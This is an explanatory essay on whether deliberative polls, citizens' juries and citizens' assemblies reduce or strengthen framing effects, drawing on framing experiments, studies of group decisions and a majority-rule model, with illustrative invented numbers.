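# Deliberative polls and citizens' juries as a remedy for framing effects

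## What is framing dependence, and how could deliberation cure it?

A framing effect is a change in people's judgments caused by how a question or issue is presented. If a survey finds that most people favour a policy under one description and oppose it under another, it is hard to say what the public's opinion is. A judgment is framing-dependent to the degree that a different presentation would have changed it.

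One proposed remedy is deliberation. Organizers convene a mini-public, a group of ordinary people usually chosen at least partly by lot, and give them information and time to discuss an issue before asking what they think. The main formats are the deliberative poll, the citizens' jury and the citizens' assembly. Deliberation might reduce framing effects because participants give considered answers instead of quick ones, but it might also introduce new ones because organizers have a good deal of control over how participants encounter the issue.

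### Two kinds of frame

The best-known demonstration is in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, where the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease likely to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes. One group of 152 read that the first programme would save 200 people for certain, while the second offered a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of these students, 72% chose the first programme. Another group of 155 read that under the first programme 400 people would die for certain, while under the second there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the first programme. Saving 200 out of 600 means that 400 die, so the options were the same in both versions. Tversky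 and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

In their explanation, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each additional life saved or lost matters a little less to them than the one before. Saving 600 people then feels less than three times as good as saving 200, so a one-third chance of saving 600 looks worse than saving 200 for certain. Similarly, 600 deaths feel less than one and a half times as bad as 400, so a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths looks better than 400 certain deaths.

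The political scientist James Druckman, in *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence* (2001), classes this as an equivalency framing effect. An equivalency frame is one of two wordings that state the same facts, such as 95% employment and 5% unemployment. The wordings may differ by only a verb. In surveys from the mid-1970s that Druckman cites, 44% to 48% of Americans would "not allow" a Communist to give a speech, but only about 22% would "forbid" it.

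An emphasis frame stresses one relevant consideration over others. Nelson, Clawson and Oxley (1997), in *Media Framing of a Civil Liberties Conflict and Its Effect on Tolerance*, showed people one of two local news stories about a Ku Klux Klan rally, which treated it either as a free speech issue or as a disruption of public order. Viewers of the free speech story expressed more tolerance for the Klan, and a second experiment with a simulated electronic news service gave the same result. The frames seem to have worked by changing how important people thought public order was. They did not change how readily free speech or public order came to mind.

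Framing effects are more troubling in the choice between the two programmes than in the case of the Klan rally. Someone who prefers the safe programme under one wording and the gamble under the other violates what Druckman calls preference invariance, the requirement that preferences should not depend on arbitrary features of a problem's description. Such a person has no stable preference for a government to respond to. It is harder to find a mistake in the Klan rally case, because free speech and public order are both relevant, and a viewer who gives more weight to one of them after hearing about it has made no logical error. Druckman concludes from the evidence that citizens mostly use frames in a reasoned way, though there are isolated cases of incompetence.

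Emphasis frames remain troubling because somebody else picks the emphasis. The political scientist William Riker argued that politicians often win by changing which dimension of an issue is at stake, without persuading anyone to change their position on the old one. He called this heresthetic. For example, a politician who is losing an argument about public order can turn it into one about free speech. A cure for emphasis framing would mean that people who have considered both free speech and public order reach the same judgment whichever they heard about first.

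### How the three formats work

The two oldest of these exercises began independently. In Germany, the sociologist Peter Dienel devised the planning cell, in which about two dozen randomly selected residents study a local problem for a few days, often with several cells working in parallel. In the United States, Ned Crosby conceived the citizens' jury in 1971 while writing a dissertation on social ethics, and he held his first jury in 1974. According to the Robert Bosch Stiftung's *Country report Germany* (2024), the two men learned of each other only in 1980. Accounts differ on when the first planning cell took place. *Eulogy for a Deliberative Democracy Pioneer* gives 1971, while *Germany is world champion of citizens' assemblies*, on the German website Bürgerrat, places the earliest ones in the town of Schwelm in 1972, where residents spent an afternoon discussing whether household waste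 belonged in bins or bags. James Fishkin, a political scientist now at Stanford, proposed the deliberative poll in 1988.

A **deliberative poll** surveys a random sample, briefs its members, has them discuss the issue and question experts, and surveys them again. Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell (2002), in *Considered Opinions*, describe the first one, on crime, held in Manchester in April 1994. Interviewers questioned 869 British voters, 74% of those they had tried to reach, and invited them to an expenses-paid weekend with a £50 payment. Of these, 301 came. Beforehand they received a booklet explaining the main proposals political leaders were discussing, with arguments for and against each. On Saturday they spent three and a half hours in small groups with trained moderators, three hours questioning panels of experts, and another hour in their groups. On Sunday they questioned members of parliament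 from the three main parties for two hours, met in their groups again, and filled out the same questionnaire as at the start. Participants in a deliberative poll do not have to agree on anything. Organizers measure the change in individual answers, which they collect confidentially so that nobody feels obliged to go along with the group.

Who prepares the briefing materials, meaning the documents, videos and expert sessions that organizers provide, varies from poll to poll. In Manchester, a newspaper, *The Independent*, drafted the booklet with help from the Kettering Foundation, an American organization with long experience of public discussion forums. For a 2023 event on online misinformation, a committee under the physicist Saul Perlmutter developed the materials, as Stanford FSI reported in *Deliberative Democracy Lab to Demonstrate Deliberative Polling® Method*. Fishkin writes in *Deliberative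 Public Consultation via Deliberative Polling* that the materials should contain the strongest evidence-based arguments for and against specified proposals, and that an advisory board whose members hold different views on the issue should vet both the materials and the proposals.

A **citizens' jury** is much smaller than a deliberative poll and ends in a joint statement. *Components of a Citizens Jury*, from the Jefferson Center, which Crosby founded, recommends fifteen to twenty-four people, though the Center has worked with as few as twelve. Staff draw a random pool and select from it so that the jury resembles its community in traits such as age, education, race and political affiliation. Over three to six days the jurors hear witnesses, some of whom supply background while others argue for a position. Moderators keep the discussion on the question and stop any one juror from dominating.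 The jurors rate the staff for fairness each day, and at the end they give recommendations in their own words. Because jurors get much of their information from witnesses, the choice of witnesses matters in the same way as the choice of text in a deliberative poll.

A **citizens' assembly** is a longer and larger version of the jury, usually commissioned by a government. British Columbia held the first in 2004, on electoral reform. In *Models of representative deliberative processes*, a chapter of a 2020 report by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), Ieva Česnulaitytė counted six assemblies. They averaged 90 members and almost 19 days of meetings over about eleven months. An independent advisory group of researchers often prepares the evidence. Members hear experts, interest groups and people affected by the issue, and they take submissions from the wider public.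 They can commonly ask for more information or other speakers, which the long timetable makes practical. Facilitators then help them weigh the options, and they vote on recommendations, usually by majority. A minority report often records the views that lost.

In each of these formats, organizers have to decide before the participants arrive what the problem is, what the options are and which considerations are relevant. Together, these decisions make up the organizer frame. In Schwelm, the choice between bins and bags made containers the issue and left aside, for example, how much rubbish the town ought to be producing.

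### Two rival claims

On the optimistic view, discussion weakens frames because it exposes people to several of them. Luskin and colleagues point out that people mostly talk with others very like themselves and choose news that suits them, so a single description of an issue can go unchallenged for years. Random sampling and random assignment to small groups put participants in conversation with people unlike themselves. A participant who thinks of a Klan rally as a question of free speech sits next to someone who thinks of the broken windows, and the moderator makes sure both speak. Once each has considered the other's point, which one the evening news stressed should matter less. Druckman and Nelson provide some experimental support in *Framing and Deliberation*, which found that conversation can cancel the influence of elite frames under certain conditions.

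The sceptical view is that all participants receive the organizers' frame and that their judgment follows it. Participants in a deliberative poll read the same booklet and answer questions written before they met. According to What UK Thinks's *What is deliberative polling?*, the content of the briefing materials guides their discussions. Česnulaitytė, who does not oppose the method, calls its design very rigid and says it leaves participants no room to influence the process. If the booklet treats crime as a matter of policing and sentencing, participants with different outlooks may still spend the weekend discussing policing and sentencing. Balancing the arguments for and against longer sentences does not show that sentencing was the right topic to debate.

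### Measuring the effect

Deciding between these views takes a measure. Let F be the difference in average opinion between people who have seen frame A and people who have seen frame B:

F = (average opinion under frame A) − (average opinion under frame B)

In the disease problem, F was 72 − 22 = 50 percentage points. Deliberation is a remedy if the absolute value of F is smaller after discussion than without it. The full test therefore needs people randomly assigned to four groups, one for each frame with discussion and one for each frame without.

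Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose a town is thinking of putting cameras in its streets, and residents rate the plan from 0 to 100. Frame A presents the cameras as a measure against crime, and frame B presents them as a matter of privacy. Without discussion, average support is 70 under A and 50 under B. Discussion could then have any of these results:

| | Frame A (crime) | Frame B (privacy) | F |
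|---|---|---|---|
| Without discussion | 70 | 50 | 20 |
| Discussion weakens the frames | 62 | 58 | 4 |
| Discussion raises support but leaves the frames alone | 78 | 58 | 20 |
| Discussion strengthens the frames | 80 | 45 | 35 |

Only the second row describes a remedy. In the third row, opinion moved by eight points in both groups, but the framing effect did not shrink. A large shift in opinion therefore doesn't show that discussion has reduced framing effects.

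An ordinary deliberative poll provides less information than this table because all participants get the same materials. Suppose the organizers write their booklet around crime, and average support rises from 60 before the event to 68 after it. With a booklet about privacy, support might also have risen to 68. F after discussion would then be zero, and people would have been responding to something both booklets contained, such as evidence on what cameras cost and how many burglaries they prevent. But support could instead have fallen to 48. F would then be 20, just as large as without any discussion, and the result would have depended on who wrote the booklet. The organizers see 60 and 68 in both cases, so the before-and-after shift cannot show them which claim is right.

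An unchanged average is no more informative than a shift. Evidence about cost might lower support by ten points while the crime frame raises it by ten, leaving the average at 60. A booklet that framed the same evidence around privacy might have produced 40.

A control group helps show whether the event itself changed opinion. Luskin and colleagues describe the deliberative poll as a quasi-experiment with "one grand treatment", which covers everything from the invitation to the final questionnaire, and they acknowledge that the Manchester event had no randomly assigned control group. Several later polls also interviewed a separate random sample by telephone at about the time of the final questionnaire. If that sample in the camera example still averaged 60, the organizers could rule out a burglary in the news as the cause of the rise and would know that the event had changed opinion. But neither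 the participants nor the telephone sample would have read a privacy booklet, so F would still be unknown.

Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which has used its method more than 150 times, says in *What is Deliberative Polling®?* that changes of opinion represent "the conclusions the public would reach" with more information and engagement. The before-and-after design supports only a narrower claim about what people conclude after a particular booklet, set of experts and set of questions. The broader claim holds only if other reasonable materials would have led to about the same conclusions, meaning that F is small.

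Both claims can also be true of the same event. Suppose half the participants have read about crime in their newspaper and the other half about privacy, and their averages are 70 and 50. All of them then get the crime booklet, talk for a weekend, and end at 75 and 73. F for the newspaper frames has fallen from 20 to 2, so discussion has nearly removed the newspapers' effect, but it may have done so by giving everyone the booklet's frame instead. F measures only the effect of the frames that somebody varied, so a small F is no evidence about any others.

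F is also harder to measure in a small group. The deliberative polls in the OECD's data had 226 participants on average. Suppose organizers split such a poll between two booklets, 113 people each, and individual ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points. The standard error of F is then 25 × √(2/113), or about 3.3 points, and the 95% margin is about 6.5 points either way. A poll of that size could detect an F of 20 but could not distinguish an F of 4 from zero. Splitting a single jury of 24 gives a margin of about 20 points, so the exercise is pointless unless organizers run many juries. The true margins are wider, because people in the same discussion group influence one another and their answers are not independent. Fishkin similarly complains that citizens' juries are too small for anyone to tell a real change of opinion from chance.

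## Does discussion among people shown different frames cancel the effect?

The best evidence for the remedy comes from two laboratory experiments that randomly assigned people both to frames and to different kinds of discussion. James Druckman ran one with Kjersten Nelson and the other alone. In both, the framing effect shrank when people who had seen different frames talked to each other. But in the experiment Druckman ran alone, it shrank more when people read the other frame and talked to nobody.

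### A conversation about campaign finance

In *Framing and Deliberation* (2003), Druckman and Nelson had 261 people read a news article about campaign finance reform. One version presented reform as a way to limit the influence of special interests, and the other as a threat to free speech. Some participants then gave their opinions without talking to anyone. Others first discussed the issue in groups of about four. Everyone in a same-frame group had read the same version, while mixed groups included readers of both.

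Participants rated their support for reform on a seven-point scale. The gap between the two frames was 0.75 points without discussion, 0.67 after discussion in same-frame groups, and 0.15 after discussion in mixed groups. Discussion therefore removed about 11% of the effect in same-frame groups and about 80% in mixed groups.

Members of the same-frame groups also had to put their views into words, listen to other people and spend longer on the subject. If any of that were enough to weaken a frame, the gap should have fallen in their groups too. It barely moved, which suggests that people need to hear from someone who was shown a different frame.

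Druckman and Nelson also examined how the frames worked, using path analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. The article changed which considerations participants thought were important, and those considerations predicted their opinion of reform. This differs from ordinary persuasion, in which people come to believe something new about the proposal. Two readers can agree that reform would restrict some political advertising and reduce the power of donors, yet disagree about reform because they weigh those consequences differently.

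A simple model makes the process concrete. Suppose a person's support for reform is a weighted average of two ratings:

support = w × (rating on special interests) + (1 − w) × (rating on free speech)

Say someone gives reform 7 for its effect on special interests and 2 for its effect on free speech. If the special interests article leads this person to set w at 0.575, support is 4.875. If the free speech article leads the same person to set w at 0.425, support is 4.125. This fairly small shift in weight is enough to produce a gap of 0.75, as in the experiment, although neither rating has changed. To reduce the gap to 0.15, conversation would have to bring the two weights within 0.03 of each other, but it would not have to change anyone's mind about what reform does.

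The path analysis is weaker evidence than the comparison between groups. Druckman and Nelson assigned the articles at random, but they could not assign what people considered important. Someone who already disliked reform might have rated free speech as important to justify that view. Still, the result fits the earlier experiment on the Ku Klux Klan rally, in which news stories also seemed to change how important people considered public order.

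The numbers are also less precise than they look. If the 261 participants were spread evenly over the two frames and three discussion conditions, each combination had about 43 people. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, typical of a seven-point scale, each gap would have a 95% margin of error of about ±0.63 points. The gap of 0.75 would then be distinguishable from zero, but the gap of 0.15 would not. The difference between the same-frame and mixed gaps, 0.52 points, would be only a little over one standard error. It would reach two standard errors only if the standard deviation were below about 0.9. Statistical controls can improve precision, but group members' influence on one another reduces it. The pattern fits the optimistic view, but a single experiment of this size cannot establish how much of the effect mixed conversation removes.

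The framing effect had faded within ten days. This is reassuring about the power of a single news article, but it makes it hard to know how long the benefit of conversation lasts, because once the gap has disappeared among people who never discussed the issue, discussion has nothing left to reduce. In politics, campaigns repeat their frames for months, so the effect may not fade. Timing also matters for a deliberative poll, because participants give their final answers while any effect of the event on what they consider important is still fresh.

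### The other frame without the conversation

People in a mixed group both discuss the problem and encounter a second frame. Druckman separated these two influences in *Political Preference Formation* (2004), an experiment with 580 participants and four problems that used equivalency frames, including the disease problem. Without any discussion, some participants saw only one frame and others also saw the opposite frame. The rest talked in groups whose members had seen either the same frame or different ones.

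Druckman counted how often participants made the "negative" choice, the one that negative wording tends to encourage. In the disease problem, this is the gamble. In the control group, where participants saw one frame and had no discussion, the predicted probability of making mostly negative choices was 0.47 after negative frames and 0.12 after positive ones, a framing effect of 0.35.

When participants also saw the opposite frame, the gap fell to 0.07, which was not statistically significant. Discussion in mixed groups reduced the effect but did not remove it, so reading the opposite frame worked better than talking to people who had read it.

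This part of the evidence is also statistically stronger. If the 580 participants were split evenly across two frames and four conditions, each combination had about 72 people. The fall from 0.35 to 0.07 would then be about 2.7 standard errors, which is unlikely to be due to chance. The remaining gap of 0.07 is less certain. Its 95% margin of error would be about 0.15 either way, so the true effect could still be 0.2.

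When people reconsider after seeing the opposite frame, its content is a likelier cause than the second look at the problem. A second look might lead people to reconsider whatever the wording, but Druckman also tested re-exposure, and choices barely differed (54% against 53%).

The opposite frame probably works so well in these problems because everyone receives it in writing and in full. Someone who reads both versions of the disease problem can notice that they match, and will then want to answer them alike. In a mixed group, members notice this only if the conversation brings it out. One member may say that the gamble is reckless and another that it is the only hope, and the group may spend its few minutes on attitudes to risk without anyone noticing that they have read different descriptions of the same problem.

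Members of same-frame groups became more confident in their framed choices after discussion. Because everyone they agreed with had started from the same wording, their confidence was no sign that they would make the same choice under a different one. In some other experiments, the framing effect also persisted after group discussion.

Discussion seems to counter the framing effect because it exposes people to the second frame. If so, organizers who want to protect people from a particular wording could print both wordings in the questionnaire, which is cheaper than a weekend of discussion. Discussion would need to offer something more to justify its cost. It might bring out a frame that the organizers had not thought of, since a questionnaire can only include wordings that its writers already know.

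This inference is secure only for equivalency frames. The campaign finance experiment compared no discussion, same-frame discussion and mixed discussion, so it did not test whether reading both articles in silence would have worked as well as a mixed group. Seeing two emphasis frames does not expose a mistake, so a person who has read about special interests and free speech still has to decide how much each matters. Studies that gave people competing emphasis frames provide evidence on what happens then.

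### What happens when people hear both sides

Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault argued that framing research had exaggerated the problem by showing people one side at a time, whereas in politics citizens usually hear competing frames from each side. In *The Structure of Political Argument and the Logic of Issue Framing* (2004), they asked people whether a hate group should be allowed to hold a political rally. Support was 85% when the question mentioned the importance of free speech and 45% when it mentioned the risk of violence. People who heard both considerations answered about the same as people who heard neither.

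Sniderman and Theriault argue that people already have values that bear on such questions. A single frame can draw someone away from those values, as when a person who cares most about order hears only about free speech. If that person hears both considerations, they can choose the side that fits their values. The respondents answered a survey without discussing it, which supports the idea that hearing the second frame is enough.

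In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), however, Dennis Chong and Druckman found that a strong frame and a weak one did not cancel when people saw both. Opinion followed the strong frame, and repeating the weak one did little to help it. They had first asked people to rate how convincing various frames were, and then tested strong and weak ones against each other. On a proposal to limit urban growth, for example, the protection of open space was a strong frame in favour, while the claim that voters lacked the competence to decide such a technical matter was a weak frame against.

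Suppose 50% of people support a growth limit when they hear no frame. The open space frame alone raises support to 65%, and the voter competence frame alone lowers it to 47%. If the effects add up, support among people who hear both frames will be 62%. Even though these people have heard one frame from each side, their support is much closer to the 65% produced by the open space frame alone than to the original 50%.

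The two studies are compatible if Sniderman and Theriault's frames were about equally strong. Free speech and the risk of violence are both familiar considerations that most people take seriously, so they could offset each other in a way that open space and voter competence could not. If so, presenting both sides cancels a framing effect only when the two frames are about equally strong. A strong frame is also not necessarily sound, because Chong and Druckman's ratings measured only how convincing people found it, and people may be convinced by an appeal to a fear or a familiar symbol.

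This complicates the result from the mixed groups. A small gap after discussion means that people ended up in about the same place whichever frame they saw first. That place could be a compromise, but it could also be the position favoured by the stronger frame. The following invented results for support for a policy show the difference:

| | Began with frame A | Began with frame B | F |
|---|---|---|---|
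| No discussion | 70 | 50 | 20 |
| Mixed discussion, frames equally strong | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Mixed discussion, frame A much stronger | 69 | 69 | 0 |

F is zero after both mixed discussions, but in the last row the people who began with frame A hardly moved, while those who began with frame B adopted A's emphasis. Whether this is a problem depends on why A was stronger. The B readers were right to move if A drew attention to a serious consequence they had overlooked. But if A was merely more frightening, discussion spread its influence to people who would otherwise not have been affected.

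### Unframed opinion is not the correct opinion

Researchers can test whether discussion cancels a framing effect by comparing each group with a control group that saw no frame. If discussion brings opinion back to the control group's level, it has worked by this measure. Druckman points out that such a return does not prove the control group's opinion is any better.

People in a control group don't see the experimenter's frame, but they are still framed by whatever they last heard about the question on the news or from a friend. They may also know very little about it. Someone who has never thought about the effect of campaign finance rules on political speech could learn something from an article that stresses it, and would then have a good reason to move away from the control group's position. Druckman's 2001 review also supports the conclusion that a framed opinion is not automatically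 worse.

Equivalency frames often have no unframed version to compare against. A description of the disease problem, for example, has to mention the people who live, the people who die, or both. The reasonable standard here is consistency across wordings, which can be tested without a control group. But consistency doesn't settle which answer is right, because someone who takes the gamble under both wordings is as consistent as someone who refuses it under both.

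For emphasis frames, even consistency is only a partial test. If people end at the same level of support whichever article they read first, whoever reached them first has lost some influence, which is a benefit. But an experiment that measures only support cannot show whether people gave the arguments the right weight.

### From the laboratory to a mini-public

Participants in Druckman's two experiments were mostly students, who are younger than the general public and more used to discussing abstract problems with strangers. Their discussions lasted five or six minutes. A deliberative poll allows several hours, which gives participants far more time to discover that they started from different frames, but also more time to settle into a shared view and defer to the most confident speaker. The short experiments cannot show which of these would matter more over a weekend.

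The experimenters also introduced the frames only a few minutes before the discussion, so participants had little reason to be attached to them. A person who has thought of crime as a matter of punishment for thirty years, and votes accordingly, may not give up that emphasis as easily as a student who has just picked it up from an article.

Planting the frames had another consequence, which is that Druckman and Nelson could guarantee that a mixed group was mixed. Organizers who assign people to groups at random cannot. Suppose a share p of the public sees an issue through frame A and everyone else sees it through frame B. The chance that a random group of n people includes both is

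1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the public is evenly divided between frames A and B, a randomly drawn group of four will include both about 88% of the time. If 90% of the public holds frame A, the figure drops to 34%. Larger groups are more likely to include both frames. With twelve members and the same 90% majority, 72% of groups will include at least one person who holds frame B, but that person may be alone and has to speak up for the others to benefit. If nobody in the country has thought of the issue in a particular way, random selection cannot bring that frame into the group.

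The framing effect has been replicated convincingly, at least for the disease problem. Klein, Ratliff, Vianello and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, repeated the problem with 36 samples and more than 6,000 participants in all, and found an effect roughly half the original size. Their participants answered individually, so the study did not test the effect of discussion. A replication of the mixed-group result would need to be large too, with many separate groups for each frame. It should also include people who read both frames but talk to nobody, to separate any benefit of seeing the second frame from any benefit of discussion.

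## Why do some groups keep the frame or strengthen it?

After discussion, Druckman and Nelson's same-frame groups showed almost as large a framing effect as people who had no discussion. The participants gave their opinions individually, but a citizens' jury has to agree on joint recommendations. When experimenters ask groups for a joint choice, the framing effect is sometimes larger than among individuals.

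### Groups that choose together

In *Group diversity and decision quality*, Yaniv (2011) presented people with a choice between a risky option and a risk-free one, framed in one of two ways. Participants gave their individual preferences, then considered the same problem or a related one as a group. The framing effect grew in groups whose members had all seen the same frame and fell to zero in mixed groups, which agrees with Druckman's finding that mixing helps. Yaniv connects the growth with group polarization, in which people who already lean the same way tend to lean further after talking.

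Milch, Weber and colleagues (2009), in *From individual preference construction to group decisions*, found no such growth. They recruited 34 groups of three from clubs, laboratories and offices in and around Columbia University, so the members of each group already had some connection. The task was a version of the disease problem in which West Nile virus threatened 600 students. The gain frame described how many students each programme would protect, and the loss frame described how many would fall ill. All three members of a group read the same frame.

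Among individuals, 50% chose the gamble under the gain frame and 80% under the loss frame, a gap of 30 points. Among groups, the figures were 56% and 82%, a gap of 26 points. Only the individuals' gap was statistically significant, but this is weak evidence that discussion reduced the framing effect, because the 95% margin on the groups' gap is about 30 points either way. When Milch and colleagues compared groups with individuals directly, they found no significant difference.

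Kerr, MacCoun and Kramer (1996) had warned in *Bias in Judgment* that groups can look less biased than they are, because putting people into threes leaves a third as many decisions to analyse and makes a bias of the same size harder to detect. Handgraaf, Milch and colleagues (2012), in *Web-conferencing as a viable method for group decision research*, later ran the virus task with 33 more groups, who talked by conference call, and combined the two samples. Among the 64 usable groups, 56% chose the gamble under the gain frame and 85% under the loss frame, a significant difference. This gap of 29 points was nearly as large as the gap of about 33 points among individuals in the combined sample.

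It is a little surprising that the groups did no better, since only one member had to point out that protecting 200 students leaves 400 to fall ill. Milch and colleagues had expected groups to be less sensitive to the wording. The reasons participants wrote down offer a partial explanation. Both individuals and groups mentioned illness or death mostly under the loss frame. Individuals averaged 0.80 mentions under the loss frame and 0.25 under the gain frame, while groups averaged 0.56 and 0.11. Groups did escape the frame in one respect, writing about helping or saving about equally often under both frames, while individuals did so twice as often under the gain frame. But the groups' choices still differed between frames almost as much as the individuals' did.

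Some groups may keep or strengthen the frame partly because the disease problem leaves out information. The certain option mentions only the people saved or only the people lost, while the gamble mentions both possible outcomes. *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions* covers 81 variants of such problems and reports that the usual pattern can grow, disappear or reverse depending on whether the descriptions contain the positive half of the information, the negative half or both. Members of a mixed group have seen both halves between them. In a same-frame group, someone has to supply the missing half unprompted, and discussions in the combined sample lasted only about three and a half to five minutes on average.

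### A frame that worked in reverse

Milch and colleagues also had their groups choose between money now and money later, with real money for two groups picked in advance. In one version, the group could have $65 that day and said how much more it would need to wait three months. In the other, the group was due $75 in three months and said how much less it would accept that day. Individuals were less patient when asked about delaying a payment than when asked about bringing one forward, although economists would expect about the same patience in both versions.

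Groups that saw the question for the first time together showed the opposite pattern, with more patience in the delay version. Groups whose members had already decided alone leaned the same way as individuals, though not significantly. There were only about nine groups for each combination of version and preparation, so the reversal needs replication. If it is real, testing two wordings on individuals is a poor way to predict their effect on a group.

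Given the reversal, the order of events in a mini-public may also matter. Participants in a deliberative poll fill out the questionnaire before they meet, as the prepared groups did, but jurors may not see the detailed question until they are in the room. On the virus task, however, deciding alone beforehand made no difference, so preparation does not seem to matter for every kind of frame.

Earlier experiments were no more consistent. Milch and colleagues describe one by Neale, Bazerman and colleagues (1986), in which the framing effect shrank when people answered several problems alone and then reconsidered them in groups under the same wording. Neale and colleagues suggested that groups focus on what is relevant and ignore the wording. Paese, Bieser and Tubbs (1993) got mixed results across four scenarios. On their version of the disease problem, the effect grew in groups that kept the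 wording their members had already seen, at least under the gain frame, and shrank in groups that received the opposite wording. This again suggests that exposure to a second frame matters more than discussion. The results were so hard to classify that Kerr and colleagues, in their review, report in one place that discussion strengthened the framing effect in the Paese experiment and in another that it made no difference.

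Kerr and colleagues found fewer than 30 studies that compared individuals with groups on any bias. Discussion strengthened some biases, weakened others and did not change the rest. Strengthening was the most common result, but it did not predominate, and neither the type of bias nor the type of task explained the pattern. They concluded that neither groups nor individuals are more biased in general, and used a model to work out when each would be.

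### The arithmetic of a majority

The model, which the psychologist J. H. Davis introduced in 1973, starts from what members think before they talk and applies a rule that turns those opinions into a group decision. Under the simplest rule, the option that most members favoured at the start wins. Suppose 60% of individuals choose an option under frame A and 40% choose it under frame B. In a group of five who have all seen frame A, the option wins if three, four or five of them favour it:

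10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.68

Swapping 0.6 and 0.4 gives 0.32 for a group that has seen frame B. The framing effect is 20 points among individuals and about 37 points among groups.

Nobody in this calculation has persuaded anybody. The five could vote without a word and the gap would still grow, because a majority vote turns a modest lean in opinion into a fairly reliable win. The gap grows further with the size of the group, and it shrinks if some members have seen the other frame:

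| Who decides | Chance of choosing the option, all or most shown A | Chance of choosing the option, all or most shown B | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 60% | 40% | 20 |
| Five people, same frame | 68% | 32% | 37 |
| Twenty-five people, same frame | 85% | 15% | 69 |
| Five people, split three to two | 54% | 46% | 8 |

Yaniv's same-frame groups may have strengthened the effect while Druckman and Nelson's did not because the studies measured different things. Yaniv measured the preferences of groups, and a tendency to side with the majority would be enough to widen the gap between frames in same-frame groups and narrow it in mixed ones. Druckman and Nelson collected individual ratings after the discussion, so counting votes cannot explain the result in their mixed groups, where some members must have changed their minds.

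A citizens' jury differs from a deliberative poll in the same way. A poll reports private answers, so in this example F would stay at 20 unless the discussion itself changed it. But the gap would be larger again if a minister looked only at whether more than half the participants were in favour.

Majority decisions can also make a framing effect smaller. If 90% of individuals choose an option under frame A and 80% under frame B, groups of five will choose it about 99% and 94% of the time, so the gap shrinks from 10 points to about 5. The wording rarely changes the outcome because the option has a comfortable majority under either frame. It is most likely to do so on close questions, where the two frames put opinion on opposite sides of 50%. *Bias in Jurors vs Bias in Juries* (1999) applies the same point to trials. An earlier experiment had suggested that information jurors should ignore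 generally influences juries less than it influences individual jurors. According to the model, this should hold only in relatively extreme cases.

Some evidence from other biases fits this pattern. People sometimes judge two events together to be more likely than one of them alone, which cannot be true. In the studies Kerr and colleagues reviewed, groups made this mistake more often than individuals when most individuals made it, and less often when few did. In experiments reported in *Propagation of individual bias through group judgment*, majority rule combined individual information well on certain problems but failed to reduce individual bias on the hardest ones.

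The virus experiments cannot show whether their groups followed the majority. In the combined sample, 48% of individuals chose the gamble under the gain frame and 81% under the loss frame, a gap of 33 points. If groups of three followed the majority, 47% and 90% of them would choose it, a gap of 43 points. The observed gap between groups was 29 points, with a margin of about 21 points either way, so the data are consistent with majority rule and also with discussion leaving the framing effect unchanged.

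Some groups follow other rules, and Kerr and colleagues mention one in which every option with at least one supporter has an equal chance of winning. In the example with 60% and 40%, a same-frame group of five using this rule would have a framing effect of about 7 points. It would look resistant to framing, but only because its decisions came close to a coin toss. A small framing effect in a group's choices is therefore weak evidence of careful judgment unless researchers also know how the group made them.

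A group can also move towards an extreme because of what it chooses to talk about. Gabbay, Kelly and colleagues (2017), in *Frame-Induced Group Polarization in Small Discussion Networks*, distinguish the quantity a group has to decide from the terms in which members discuss it. In an invented example, three people want flood walls of 1, 3 and 5 metres, and all expect walls of these heights to have a 50%, 85% and 95% chance of holding. Measured in metres, the person in the middle is equally far from the other two. If the group talks about whether the wall will hold, that person is 10 percentage points from the one who wants the highest wall and 35 from the one who wants the lowest. The two who want higher walls then nearly agree, and they may lead the group to choose a wall of about 4 metres. If the group talked about cost instead, and cost rose increasingly steeply with height, the person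 in the middle would be closer to the one who wants the lowest wall.

### Diverse people with the same frame

In the largest recent test of groups, *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making*, Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues (2022) ran three experiments on foreign policy biases that might make governments more willing to fight. One is the tendency to take risks when facing losses, as people do in the loss version of the disease problem. The others are reactive devaluation, or thinking less of an offer because an adversary made it, and the intentionality bias, or being too ready to see harm as deliberate.

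Groups were as susceptible to these biases as individuals. Groups with a hierarchy did not differ significantly from groups whose members decided as equals. Diverse groups were about as biased as more homogeneous ones, and slightly more likely to disagree.

This may not contradict the experiments in which mixed groups reduced or removed the framing effect, because Druckman and Yaniv mixed their groups by giving members different descriptions of the problem. Kerr and colleagues likewise call a group homogeneous if its members have all received the same information, even if they differ in personality or background. Kertzer and colleagues contrast diverse groups with "more homogeneous" ones, which makes diversity a matter of degree and suggests that they meant differences between the people. If so, a diverse group could include a retired soldier, a nurse and a student, none of whom had read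 about the problem in terms of gains. The study would then show that varied membership does not remove these biases, but not what happens when members start from different frames.

Differences between people can still matter if they change what gets said. Sommers (2006), in *On Racial Diversity and Group Decision Making*, had mock juries deliberate on the trial of a Black defendant. Racially diverse juries exchanged a wider range of information than all-white ones. Black jurors' contributions explained only part of this difference, because white jurors also cited more facts of the case and made fewer errors on diverse juries. *The effect of diversity on group decision-making* reports that small groups can overcome intuitive biases through dialogue, and that more cognitively diverse groups deliberated more successfully.

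These findings are compatible with Kertzer's if diversity helps only when people's backgrounds affect how they see the particular problem. People have different experiences of race and policing, so a diverse jury is likely to contain more than one view of what a trial is about. But taking risks to avoid a loss seems to be common among people of many backgrounds. If everyone in a group tends to react this way, making the group more diverse in age or occupation will not add anyone who reacts differently.

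### A jury with one briefing

Members of a citizens' jury usually arrive with different frames, but they all receive the same briefing. Discussion should therefore weaken the frames they arrive with, as long as these do differ and jurors express them. There is much less reason to expect discussion to weaken the briefing's frame. This prediction extrapolates from short laboratory conversations, though, and real jurors also hear witnesses, who may disagree about how to frame the issue.

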